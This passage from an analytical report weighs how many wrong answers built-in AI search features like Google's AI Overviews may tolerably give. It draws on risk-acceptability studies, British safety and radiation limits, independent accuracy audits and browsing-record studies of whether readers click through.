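Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans, and only 26% of the judgments called for more safety. The 1978 participants had tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two halves of the sample. The 2013 responses showed no such link, so the public may not agree with a limit derived from benefits.

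Participants also rated how voluntary each risk was, which allows a rough check on Starr. The ten activities they rated most voluntary include skiing, smoking and hunting, and the ten least voluntary include nuclear power, pesticides and vaccinations. The median acceptable risk is 1.3 to 1.8 times higher for the most voluntary ten, depending on the half of the sample used. The direction agrees with Starr, but the size of the difference means little. Participants scored risk on a scale of their own, and the most dangerous activity averaged only four or five times as much as the safest, so a ratio of 1,000 could not have appeared.

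Individual activities don't always follow the pattern. Participants rated skiing the most voluntary of the 30, yet on average they wanted it 7 to 12 times safer. They thought the risk from pesticides was about right. In a sample this small, a few extreme answers could explain the skiing result.

It is also hard to tell whether people object to having no choice or to having no control. The less voluntary participants considered a risk, the less they thought a person could avoid harm through skill or care (a correlation of 0.80). They also thought that people exposed to less voluntary risks knew less about them. With AI answers, users can have choice or control without the other. Google's users can't turn overviews off but can check one against the links below it, while someone who chose to open an assistant may find its answers at least as hard to check. If people care mainly about control,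 limits on errors should depend on how easily users can check the answers rather than on whether the product is built-in or opt-in.

### Choosing for people with different attitudes to risk

A company that sets one error limit for everyone must decide whose attitude to risk to follow. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses this problem for AI agents, programs that act for a user with little supervision. In its example, two diners agree that a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one, and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre restaurant, and neither is mistaken about the odds or the food. Similarly, two people could ask the same question with the same amount at stake and still want different error limits.

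Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a principle from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It says that someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, and that someone choosing for a group should follow its most cautious reasonable members. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without fixing them, but needs nobody's permission to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to skip the repair.

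Buchak's principle gives a reason to treat built-in answers more strictly even if searchers are no more cautious on average than assistant users. A company can infer something about people's willingness to rely on AI when they open an assistant, but almost nothing when they type a query into a search box. Because the company knows less about searchers, the principle requires it to assume they are more cautious.

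The principle can be put into the formula for the tolerable error. If the most cautious reasonable reader gives losses *k* times as much weight as gains, *c* becomes *k* times larger. The 36% limit calculated earlier for a fairly trivial question falls to 22% when *k* is 2 and 10% when *k* is 5. When the stakes are already high, doubling *k* nearly halves the limit. Making the limit ten times stricter would therefore mean counting as reasonable someone who weighs losses at least ten times as heavily as gains. For Starr's ratio, that person would have to weigh them at least 1,000 times as heavily.

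Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt the principle itself. Buchak argues that it is part of common morality, but they say she doesn't justify it. The principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose financial planner is too timid has a smaller chance of high returns and can reasonably complain about it. Assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is already risk-averse, so the argument assumes much of what it should prove. Caution also seems to have little downside in the carpool example, because the passengers lose only a few minutes. But a search engine that withholds a correct answer about a drug interaction may leave the reader with a misleading page or with nothing.

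Repetition weakens the case for caution too. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would accept 100 such tosses. Each toss is worth $125 on average (the paper prints $250), and the chance of losing money overall after 100 tosses is only about 7%. The same reasoning applies to someone who searches every day for film times and football scores, because the many right answers outweigh the occasional mistake. They may not outweigh a mistake about a dose of medicine, because the reader may not recover from it. Buchak's principle therefore supports a strict limit for built-in answers on subjects where a mistake could do serious harm much better than it supports one for all built-in answers.

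The carpool driver could also ask the passengers. A search engine could ask its users whether they want AI answers, and under Buchak's principle, it should then follow each person's reply. An off switch is a weaker substitute, because someone who never uses it may not know that it exists.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also quote a condition from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that doesn't depend on consent. Hansson holds that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. By this test, the tenth user in the earlier example has a complaint when 9% of answers are wrong, however much the other nine gain. At 2%, that user comes out slightly ahead and the complaint is much weaker. Hansson's condition therefore bases the limit on the group with the most to lose. This limit is stricter than one based on the average user, but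 it still allows a default that nobody chose.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had to turn such arguments into numbers. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, but expect those in charge to keep it under review and reduce it where they can.

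HSE set the upper limit for workers at a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year because that was the most that large groups of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. Like Starr, HSE used the risks people already run to judge what risks they may be asked to run. Its reasoning has the same weakness as his, because a miner who takes the job when no other work is available has not shown that the danger is acceptable.

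HSE set the limit for members of the public near a large industrial plant at 1 in 10,000. It chose the factor of ten without a calculation, writing only that the public limit "could not be less than ten times lower". It noted that the result matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations, following another inquiry, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it.

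HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other hazards, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, links its own decisions to that document. The document reserves the limit of 1 in 10,000 for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". This is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. Below one in a million per year, HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable for both workers and the public. If search answers followed this pattern, built-in products would have stricter limits than opt-in products for dangerous subjects and the same limit for trivial ones.

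HSE says both upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 389,000 for service workers. The main constraint on firms is a separate duty, which applies between the two boundaries, to make risks as low as is reasonably practicable. A firm must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the same rule, a search company whose error rate was already within the limit would still have to fix any mistakes it could fix cheaply.

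HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major chemical sites how to judge whether a safety measure's cost was out of proportion to its benefit. It mentions a suggestion that firms near the upper limit of tolerable risk should spend up to ten times what a measure's benefit is worth. Inspectors could ask for more if hospitals, or many children or elderly people, were nearby. A search engine also reaches people who are less able to protect themselves, and the guidance suggests that a company should spend more to prevent each error in that case, whatever the error limit is.

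HSE considers more than the average risk. In the late 1990s, the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below even the lower boundary. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. It gave public concern about such cases more weight than the low average.

HSE is also stricter about risks that don't exist yet. It advises against most new housing near hazardous plants if the residents' risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses can cost far less than making an existing plant safer. Similarly, delaying the launch of an AI feature for everyone is less disruptive than removing one that people and websites have adapted to. That would justify a stricter limit at launch, including for features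 that move from an opt-in trial to a default, as Google's overviews did.

### Radiation doses

British radiation law also treats workers and the public differently. *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* set yearly dose limits, measured in millisieverts (mSv).

| Part of the body | Adult employees | Trainees under 18 | Public | Employee limit divided by public limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body (effective dose) | 20 mSv | 6 mSv | 1 mSv | 20 |
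| Skin | 500 mSv | 150 mSv | 50 mSv | 10 |
| Lens of the eye | 20 mSv | 15 mSv | 15 mSv | 1.3 |

A single schedule thus contains three different factors. The regulations don't explain them, but HSE's *Dose monitoring, assessment and recording* says that dose limits balance the risk of exposure against the benefits of using radiation. Employees earn a living from that use, so the higher limit may reflect compensation as much as consent. Consent is not the only consideration, since a 17-year-old trainee has also chosen the work but is limited to less than a third of the whole-body dose allowed for an adult employee.

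The law also requires more than a worker's decision to take the job. An employer may let an adult receive up to 50 mSv in one year if the five-year total stays within 100 mSv, but it must first consult the affected employees and give them its reasons in writing. It must also investigate if it believes that someone has received more than 20 mSv in a year. Opening a chatbot involves no comparable safeguards, so it is doubtful that choosing to use an assistant justifies exposing users to the full level of risk allowed for workers.

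### From deaths and doses to wrong answers

If a 10% error rate were tolerable for an opt-in assistant answering a certain kind of question, each precedent would suggest a different limit for built-in answers to the same kind of question.

| Source of the factor | Times stricter for the public | Limit for built-in answers |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's lower boundary | 1 | 10% |
| Radiation dose to the eye | 1.3 | 7.5% |
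| HSE's upper limit; radiation dose to the skin | 10 | 1% |
| Radiation dose to the whole body | 20 | 0.5% |
| Starr's ratio | about 1,000 | 0.01% |

Without Starr's ratio, which has the weakest support, the results still range from 0.5% to 10%. Under all the official precedents, the public should get at least as much protection as people who chose the activity, but the precedents differ in nearly every other respect.

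HSE's limits also apply only to one person's yearly risk of death, from all exposures together, and a wrong answer is rarely fatal. Suppose someone reads 1,000 AI answers a year, 9% are wrong, and the reader accepts 40% of those, or 36 mistakes. The reader's yearly risk of death stays within HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000 if each accepted mistake has, on average, less than a 1 in 360,000 chance of killing them. To keep the yearly risk below one in a million, that chance would have to be under 1 in 36 million. Mistakes about museum hours surely meet both conditions, but mistakes about drug doses might not. A limit on deaths could therefore apply only to a few subjects and leave the overall error rate at 9%. It would also ignore the wasted time, lost money and false beliefs that make up most of the damage.

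A yearly count reflects how often people use a product. Someone who asks an assistant 50 questions a day faces many more mistakes than someone who sees two overviews a day, even if the assistant is more accurate. A regulator that followed HSE would protect both heavy users of a chosen product and occasional users of an imposed one.

Users' consent to an assistant's mistakes is often poorly informed. *Risk within reason* notes that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as large. An error rate of several percent is easier to picture, but a warning that answers "can and will make mistakes" doesn't tell users the rate.

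Even professionals can misjudge a system they have agreed to work with. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. The test driver at the wheel had completed the route more than 70 times and believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. The driver had therefore chosen the job without understanding its actual risk. American investigators found that the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by a phone, and that the disabled system would probably have prevented the crash.

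If people who open an assistant don't know how often it is wrong, the argument from consent doesn't justify allowing it more errors than built-in answers. The assistant's limit should then be tightened to match the limit for built-in answers. A company could justify the higher error allowance again by telling users the error rate for the kind of question they are asking.

A strict limit also disadvantages people who would never seek out an assistant. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk* discusses the criticism that officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous dangers and do too little about voluntary ones. HSE makes a related point about electricity, which carries a yearly risk of death of about one in a million but saves many more lives through heating, lighting and medical equipment. In the ten-user example, turning answers off would spare the tenth user a loss of 2.78*b*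 per answer, but the other nine would lose 6.1*b* between them. Some of the nine might go to an assistant instead. If its limit were ten times looser, the strict rule for search would have sent them to a less reliable source.

An off switch that people know about would serve all ten better than either extreme, because the tenth could opt out without affecting the others. It would also make AI Overviews more like the opt-in products and weaken the case for holding them to a stricter limit. That case would still hold for people who don't realize how much they have at stake, because they wouldn't know to use the switch.

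No setting can protect the people an answer is about. Like the pedestrian, a plumber whom an AI answer falsely calls a fraudster never agreed to the risk, whether the answer appeared on a search page or in an assistant the reader chose to open. HSE notes that society regulates even voluntary activities such as driving when they affect enough people. An assistant's user can't consent on behalf of the person harmed, so the limit for imposed risks should apply to false statements about others in both kinds of product.

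## Audits of live products: how often the answers are wrong

An error limit is useful only if someone can measure the errors, and Google leaves most of that work to outsiders. The computer scientist David Bader complains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the company disputes other people's tests without publishing comprehensive, independently verified figures of its own. Auditors submit questions to Google, save the AI Overviews and grade them. The error rates they find range from under 3% to over 20%, depending on what they ask and what they count as an error.

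### Questions with one right answer

The best-known result, 91% accuracy, comes from the test that Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI compiled for testing language models. OpenAI included only questions that had one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and that either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had got wrong. In one of the errors Oumi found, the overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986.

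*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews. A program entered each question into Google, retried several times if no overview appeared, and converted a screenshot of the overview into text. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with the correct answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the cited passages. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

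The 91% accuracy figure is based on overviews from 1,609 of the 4,326 searches. Oumi assessed only overviews in which every link led to a specific passage that its program could find. Of these, 137 were wrong. Allowing for sampling error, the true error rate for overviews of this kind is probably between 7% and 10%. It is unclear whether the excluded searches would have had the same error rate.

Oumi's finding about grounding rests on a much smaller sample. The Times reported that the share of correct answers not fully backed by their links had risen from 37% to 56%. Webb's figures show that this comparison covers only the 158 questions Oumi could assess in both rounds, and that the percentages are shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample.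 Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of only about eight answers.

Oumi judged grounding more strictly than accuracy. A single unsupported aside kept an overview from counting as fully backed, but an overview that answered the question correctly counted as accurate even if it got other details wrong. For example, it could give the wrong street for the Marley museum and still count as accurate if the question was about the year and it got that right.

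Google's spokesperson objected that the questions did not resemble real searches, that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and that SimpleQA was known for being full of errors. Google prefers its own corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other, but a 3-point difference would still be a third of the 9% error rate.

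Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called the objection about unrepresentative questions "somewhat valid". He also said outside tests were crucial because companies have a conflict of interest. It is unclear how much the choice of questions inflates the error rate. OpenAI selected questions its models had answered incorrectly, so they should be harder than ordinary searches. But The Decoder notes that SimpleQA is meant for models without internet access, and a date that a model gets wrong without searching may be easy to look up. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company says overviews do better because they draw on search results.

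### Claims checked against the cited pages

No answer key exists for searches that have just started trending, so Xu and colleagues checked the overviews for their trending searches against the pages the overviews cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each of 98,020 claims with the full text of those pages. It found that the pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, conflicted with one another on 1.4%, and did not mention 7.0%.

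Some of the unsupported claims may have been supported by social media posts or videos, which overviews often cite but the program did not read. If those sources supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Claims about live temperatures also failed because the cited forecasts had changed by the time the program read them. As a result, only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, compared with 95% in health.

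Other auditors found much less support. Webb reports that the cited passages supported 67% of claims. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 57% of the statements with a citation were supported. Of all the statements in the health overviews they audited, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

Differences in method explain at least part of this gap. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues looked for it on the pages attached to each statement, and Oumi looked only at the specific passages Google linked. An overview that puts the right source beside the wrong sentence therefore does better under the first method than under the other two. The stricter methods are closer to what a reader finds when checking a claim by clicking the link next to it.

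The health overviews with better support were no more accurate, so these figures mainly measure how easily readers can check an answer. Poor support could still increase harm by making wrong answers harder to catch.

### Health questions

Agnoli and colleagues used something closer to an answer key. Their questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled. For each one, physicians had listed what a good reply should include and avoid, with a median of 12 items per question. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against these lists.

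Two of the results seem to conflict. Of the 861 overviews checked against a general requirement to contain no factually incorrect information, 93.4% met it. But of the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim. One such claim was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

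Among the overviews that had passed the general check, 28% contained a claim the physicians had warned against. Part of the reason may be that advice can be harmful without including a false statement. A grader is also more likely to notice an error after being told what to look for. If that is the main reason, any audit that only asks a model whether an answer is accurate will miss errors.

The 22.2% covers only the overviews for which physicians had listed possible mistakes. They may have done so mostly where mistakes were likely, so the rate does not apply to all health overviews. The 22.2% amounts to about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded. The share with a harmful or inaccurate claim could be higher than 13%, since the lists cover only mistakes the physicians anticipated.

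Omissions were far more common than false statements. Overviews earned 21.6% of the available points for completeness and 54.2% for accuracy, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content. The completeness score is probably too low, because the physicians wrote their lists for chatbot replies, which are somewhat longer. The questions were longer than typical searches, but the main results held for the 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer.

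One of the best results was for emergencies, where Overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases, leaving about 21 failures. It is unclear how many of those advised too little urgency rather than too much. In the earlier table of tolerable errors, the limit was between 1.1% and 2.2% when a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good. Missing an emergency could easily be that harmful, so even a 5% failure rate may be too high.

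Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, had no answer key for their 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, so they compared the overview with the featured snippet, a passage that Google quotes from a single web page. In April 2025, both appeared for 322 questions, and human coders found them inconsistent for 32.3% of those. In 18.7%, the two gave different numbers, such as ages or durations. Only 1.8% were direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The other 11.8% differed in other ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound.

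If two answers give numbers or verdicts that can't both be right, at least one is wrong, though the inconsistency doesn't show which. If every numerical mismatch and direct contradiction were of this kind, the average error rate of overviews and snippets would be at least 10%. The real rate could be lower, because medical sources sometimes give different ranges for the same thing.

Hu and colleagues also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but not displayed, in the code of results pages. About 16% of these hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of visible ones, and only 31% were consistent with the snippet on the same page, compared with 67%. Many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material. Google therefore withheld answers that were worse than average, but many of those it displayed still disagreed with the snippet.

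### Questions that start from a false belief

An average error rate can hide how much more often AI answers are wrong when the correct answer is no. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI overviews of Baidu, Bing and Sogou on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs. Overviews that gave a clear answer were correct more than 82% of the time when the right answer was yes, but less than 60% of the time when it was no.

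The gap was even wider in ordinary search results, so the AI is not the only cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages may confirm true claims more readily than they deny false ones. The correct answer was yes for about 69% of their test questions, so someone checking a false rumour faces a much higher risk of error than the average suggests.

Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, studied searches that take a false belief for granted. For a week in January 2026, they searched Google for chemtrails (the belief that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather program) and 15-minute cities (an urban planning idea that some people consider a plot to monitor and control residents). The overviews generally debunked both theories, though often only by calling them misinformation. For 15-minute cities, 12.5% of overviews presented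 the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

A search such as "15 minute city segregation" produced a notably different overview from a neutral search on the same subject. Google replied that overviews aim to match web content to the words in a query, and that the vast majority are accurate. The effect of wording may not extend to every subject. When Hu and colleagues asked whether things were "safe" or "unsafe" in pregnancy, they found no sign that the tone of the answers followed the tone of the questions.

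A check of individual claims could easily miss this kind of error, because an overview can accurately say that critics fear surveillance and still leave the reader thinking that the plot might be real.

### How often an overview appears

The share of searches that return a wrong answer also depends on the activation rate, and auditors have reported rates from 3% to 96%.

| Searches | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
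|---|---|---|
| Trending searches of two words | March–April 2026 | 3.4% |
| Trending searches, first study | December 2025 | 8.1% |
| Trending searches, second study | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Shopping keywords | December 2025 | 17.4% |
| Sample of real searches on all subjects | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 64.7% |
| Pregnancy and baby care questions | April 2025 | 84% |
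| Detailed health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% |

The December 2025 figures come from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Using the same collection service in the same month, Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 51.5% of a broad sample of real searches and 8.1% of trending ones. The choice of searches can therefore produce most of the difference between the results of Aral and colleagues, who found overviews on 67% of searches, and Xu and colleagues, who found them on far fewer.

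The 51.5% is probably the best available estimate for everyday searching, but it doesn't measure Google's traffic either. Hu and colleagues explain that it draws on a collection of Bing searches that excludes infrequent ones. Overviews are more common on longer searches, so leaving out rare and specific ones could make the estimate too low.

Google seems to show AI Overviews less often for fresh news. They appeared on 4.8% of searches that had been trending for five days or less, compared with 12.7% of older ones. But when Grossman and colleagues asked what individual American politicians were known for, 93.8% of the searches returned an overview. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, also found overviews on political and news searches between April and June 2025, although Google had suggested it would limit them for hard news.

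### Why the error rates differ

The auditors' figures for Google measure different things, so they don't contradict one another.

| What the auditors counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claims that a cited page contradicts | 2.7% |
| Health overviews that fail a general check for false information | 6.6% |
| Overviews that give the wrong answer to a factual test question | 9% |
| Claims that the cited pages do not support | 11.0% |
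| Health overviews with a bad claim that physicians had named in advance | 22.2% |
| Overviews that are inconsistent with the snippet on the same page | 32.3% |

An error rate can differ several times over depending on whether it counts claims or whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. If the unsupported claims had been scattered at random, about 78% of overviews would have contained one, so the errors are partly concentrated in certain overviews, including 64 in which no claim had support.

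Overviews also scored lower on more complex health questions. They earned 77% of the points for accuracy and completeness on the simplest questions, which had only two or three items on the physicians' lists, and 36% on the most complex, which had eight or more. Most of that gap may reflect how much the physicians required. The shortest lists consisted largely of general requirements that overviews usually met, while the longer ones included details specific to the case.

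Only some of the audits count omissions as errors. If an overview left out the ulcer warning from the earlier painkiller example, Oumi would still mark it correct, and Xu and colleagues could still find support for every claim. It would lose marks only under the physicians' lists. A company could lower its error rate on the first two tests by making its answers shorter, with fewer warnings.

A numerical limit has to specify all of this. Under a limit of "no more than 10% wrong", Google's overviews would pass on Oumi's test but fail on the errors the physicians named, even though both results describe the same product within a year.

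### When a model does the grading

Google's objection to using one AI to grade another is partly right, and it applies to most of these audits. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a publicly available model related to the one in Oumi's test, to decide whether cited pages supported each statement. In a sample of 100 statements, it agreed with human coders on 81.

HallOumi and the human coders disagreed on 19 of the 100 statements. HallOumi rejected 16 that the coders had accepted and accepted three that they had rejected. Overall, the coders found support for 67 statements and HallOumi found support for 54. HallOumi therefore correctly accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements (76%) and wrongly accepted three of the 33 unsupported ones (9%).

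Auditors can use these two rates to correct a result. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should report a share of

0.761*s* + 0.091(1 − *s*)

Across the full set, 47.1% of statements were measured as supported. Solving for *s* gives (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091), or 56.7%, the corrected estimate that Agnoli and colleagues publish. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the true figure could be from 45% to 69%. Without the correction, 24% of statements would appear unsupported even if every statement in the overviews were supported.

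*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an audit of AI answers that cite videos, used three models as judges. GPT-5.2 found substantially more errors than Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because it was stricter about claims that exaggerated what the source said. Xu and colleagues used only Grok 4.1 Fast, so a different judge might have given them a higher rate than 11.0%. Their human readers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with 98. But only 40 of the 100 verdicts were that a claim had support, too few to rule out that the model wrongly accepted several percent of claims as supported.

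Oumi's own check was even smaller. Webb reports that on 25 accurate overviews, the model made no mistakes of one kind and had an error rate of about 3% for the other. That is enough for a rough estimate of grounding, but would not be enough to certify a low error rate.

Using human graders instead of models would not settle every case. Agnoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agree with one another (0.71 versus 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). If physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a requirement, an auditor can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. A strict limit would work better for clear-cut errors, such as a wrong dose, than for medical quality in general.

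### Built-in answers, assistants and ordinary results

Built-in answers might need a stricter limit if they are worse than the alternatives. In the most direct comparison, Liu and colleagues put their yes-or-no questions to three Chinese search engines, those engines' AI overviews, and three language models between January and March 2026. For the ordinary search results, they assumed that a reader accepts the first page that gives a clear yes or no. The table shows outcomes as a share of the questions for which each system returned something usable. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two columns.

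| System | Right | Wrong | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, ordinary results | 71.8% | 23.7% | 4.5% |
| Bing, ordinary results | 68.7% | 23.5% | 7.8% |
| Sogou, ordinary results | 61.6% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Baidu, AI overview | 58.4% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Bing, AI overview | 61.3% | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| Sogou, AI overview | 56.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.3% | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 47.9% | 17.2% | 34.9% |
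| Qwen-Max | 33.7% | 9.0% | 57.3% |

All nine systems were right between 73% and 79% of the time when they gave a clear answer. They differed mainly in how often they gave one. Qwen-Max produced fewer than half as many wrong answers as any of the AI overviews, largely because it gave no clear answer to most questions.

For a reader who accepts every clear answer, Qwen-Max is better than Bing's overview once a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. This threshold comes from the arithmetic used earlier for showing and withholding answers. For harmless questions, the overview is better because it answers far more of them.

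The comparison has important limits. The language models worked without web search, unlike most assistants people use now. Liu and colleagues told the models, but not the overviews, that they could answer "uncertain". The reference answers came from a model that read a passage from a dataset published in 2023, so an up-to-date answer could count as wrong. These problems make the overall error rates less trustworthy, but they don't suggest that AI overviews are much worse than the ordinary links beneath them.

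The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested four assistants that people choose to open: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue, defined as something that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%.

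That 20% is more than twice the error rate that Oumi found for overviews, but it doesn't show that assistants are less accurate, because news changes quickly and the journalists judged whole answers by professional standards instead of checking for a single fact. The figures also vary with the graders and the questions. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of answers across the whole study, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an account by one of the participating broadcasters. In the BBC's part of the study, the figure was around half. Comparing the BBC's two rounds of testing gives a better idea of the trend. BBC/EBU report that the share of answers with significant issues, across all four assistants, fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

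Copilot and Gemini are also the assistants on Windows and Android, so the results are some evidence of how operating-system assistants handle the news. They show little about notification summaries. Testing those would require comparing each summary with the original message.

Grossman and colleagues compared overviews with answers from a smaller version of Gemini with Google Search turned on. They found a large difference in tone but did not grade accuracy. On debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, 33.4% of overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Someone who reads only the first line is therefore much more likely to come away with one side of an argument from an overview than from Gemini.

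Overviews were more consistent than Gemini in which sources they cited. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same search twice, an average of 66% of the sources cited in either overview appeared in both, compared with 46% for Gemini and 78% for ordinary results. Small changes in wording, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", made the sources of overviews less consistent. Different sources usually meant different text, so two people with the same question can get different answers, especially from AI.

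In the health audit, Agnoli and colleagues note that overviews scored slightly higher for accuracy than the language models in the original HealthBench tests, but lower than the best of them for completeness. The comparison is rough because those models were about two years older than Google's and could give longer answers.

These comparisons give little reason to think that built-in answers contain more false statements than assistants' answers, though built-in answers may leave more out and take sides more readily. A much stricter limit for them would need another justification, such as users' lack of choice or their tendency to check these answers less.

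### Wrong answers and misled readers

An error rate is one of five factors in the estimate of harm, and audits also help with the activation rate. They can't measure how many readers accept a wrong answer or how much harm it does them. Suppose readers accept 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. With Oumi's error rate of 9%, overviews would be worth showing as long as accepting a wrong answer did no more than about 11 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. With the 22.2% from the physicians' named errors, the limit would be about four times. Both acceptance rates are assumptions, though. If readers accepted only 40% of wrong answers, overviews could do twice as much harm per accepted mistake and still be worth showing.

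Xu and colleagues say they measured the content of overviews, not whether readers came to believe the errors. Sap points out that, for health, outsiders also don't know what people in danger type into Google. An auditor can find that an overview gives bad advice about a drug without learning whether anyone taking that drug has seen it, or whether those who did then asked a pharmacist.

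## Browsing records and field experiments: what people do when an AI answer appears

Browsing records come somewhat closer than audits to measuring *W*, the share of wrong answers that readers accept, because they show whether someone who saw an AI Overview then opened a page that could have corrected it. They don't show what the person ended up believing.

### Clicks in Pew's browsing records

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, they visited Google's results pages 91,121 times and made 68,879 distinct searches. Pew reran the searches in April to see which produced an AI overview. About 18% did, and 58% of the participants had made at least one such search.

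| What the user did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't on the results page.

Pew counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview, and a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Pew also counted a session as over if someone left the browser for as little as five seconds, so the 26% could include people who closed it to phone a pharmacist. Because Pew collected the results pages weeks later, some people may have seen an overview that had disappeared by April, or not seen one that had appeared by then. These errors would usually make the measured difference between pages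 with and without an overview smaller than the real one.

People who see overviews also tend to type longer searches and ask more questions, which could itself affect how often they click. In Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers adjusted for this with a regression of the form

log-odds of a click = the person's usual level + effect of an overview + effects of the wording

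The wording terms cover the number of words in the search, whether it starts with a question word, and whether it contains both a noun and a verb. The overview's coefficient is −0.68, so an overview is associated with about half the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click). It is also associated with about 1.6 times the odds of ending the session.

Those figures describe short keyword searches. In the model, the overview's effect depends on the wording of the search. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the overview lowers the odds of a click by only about 21%, though some of the estimates behind that number are imprecise. Differences between people are much larger. Someone one standard deviation above the average has about five times the average person's odds of clicking, so the average click rate is a poor guide to the behavior of the people who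 check least.

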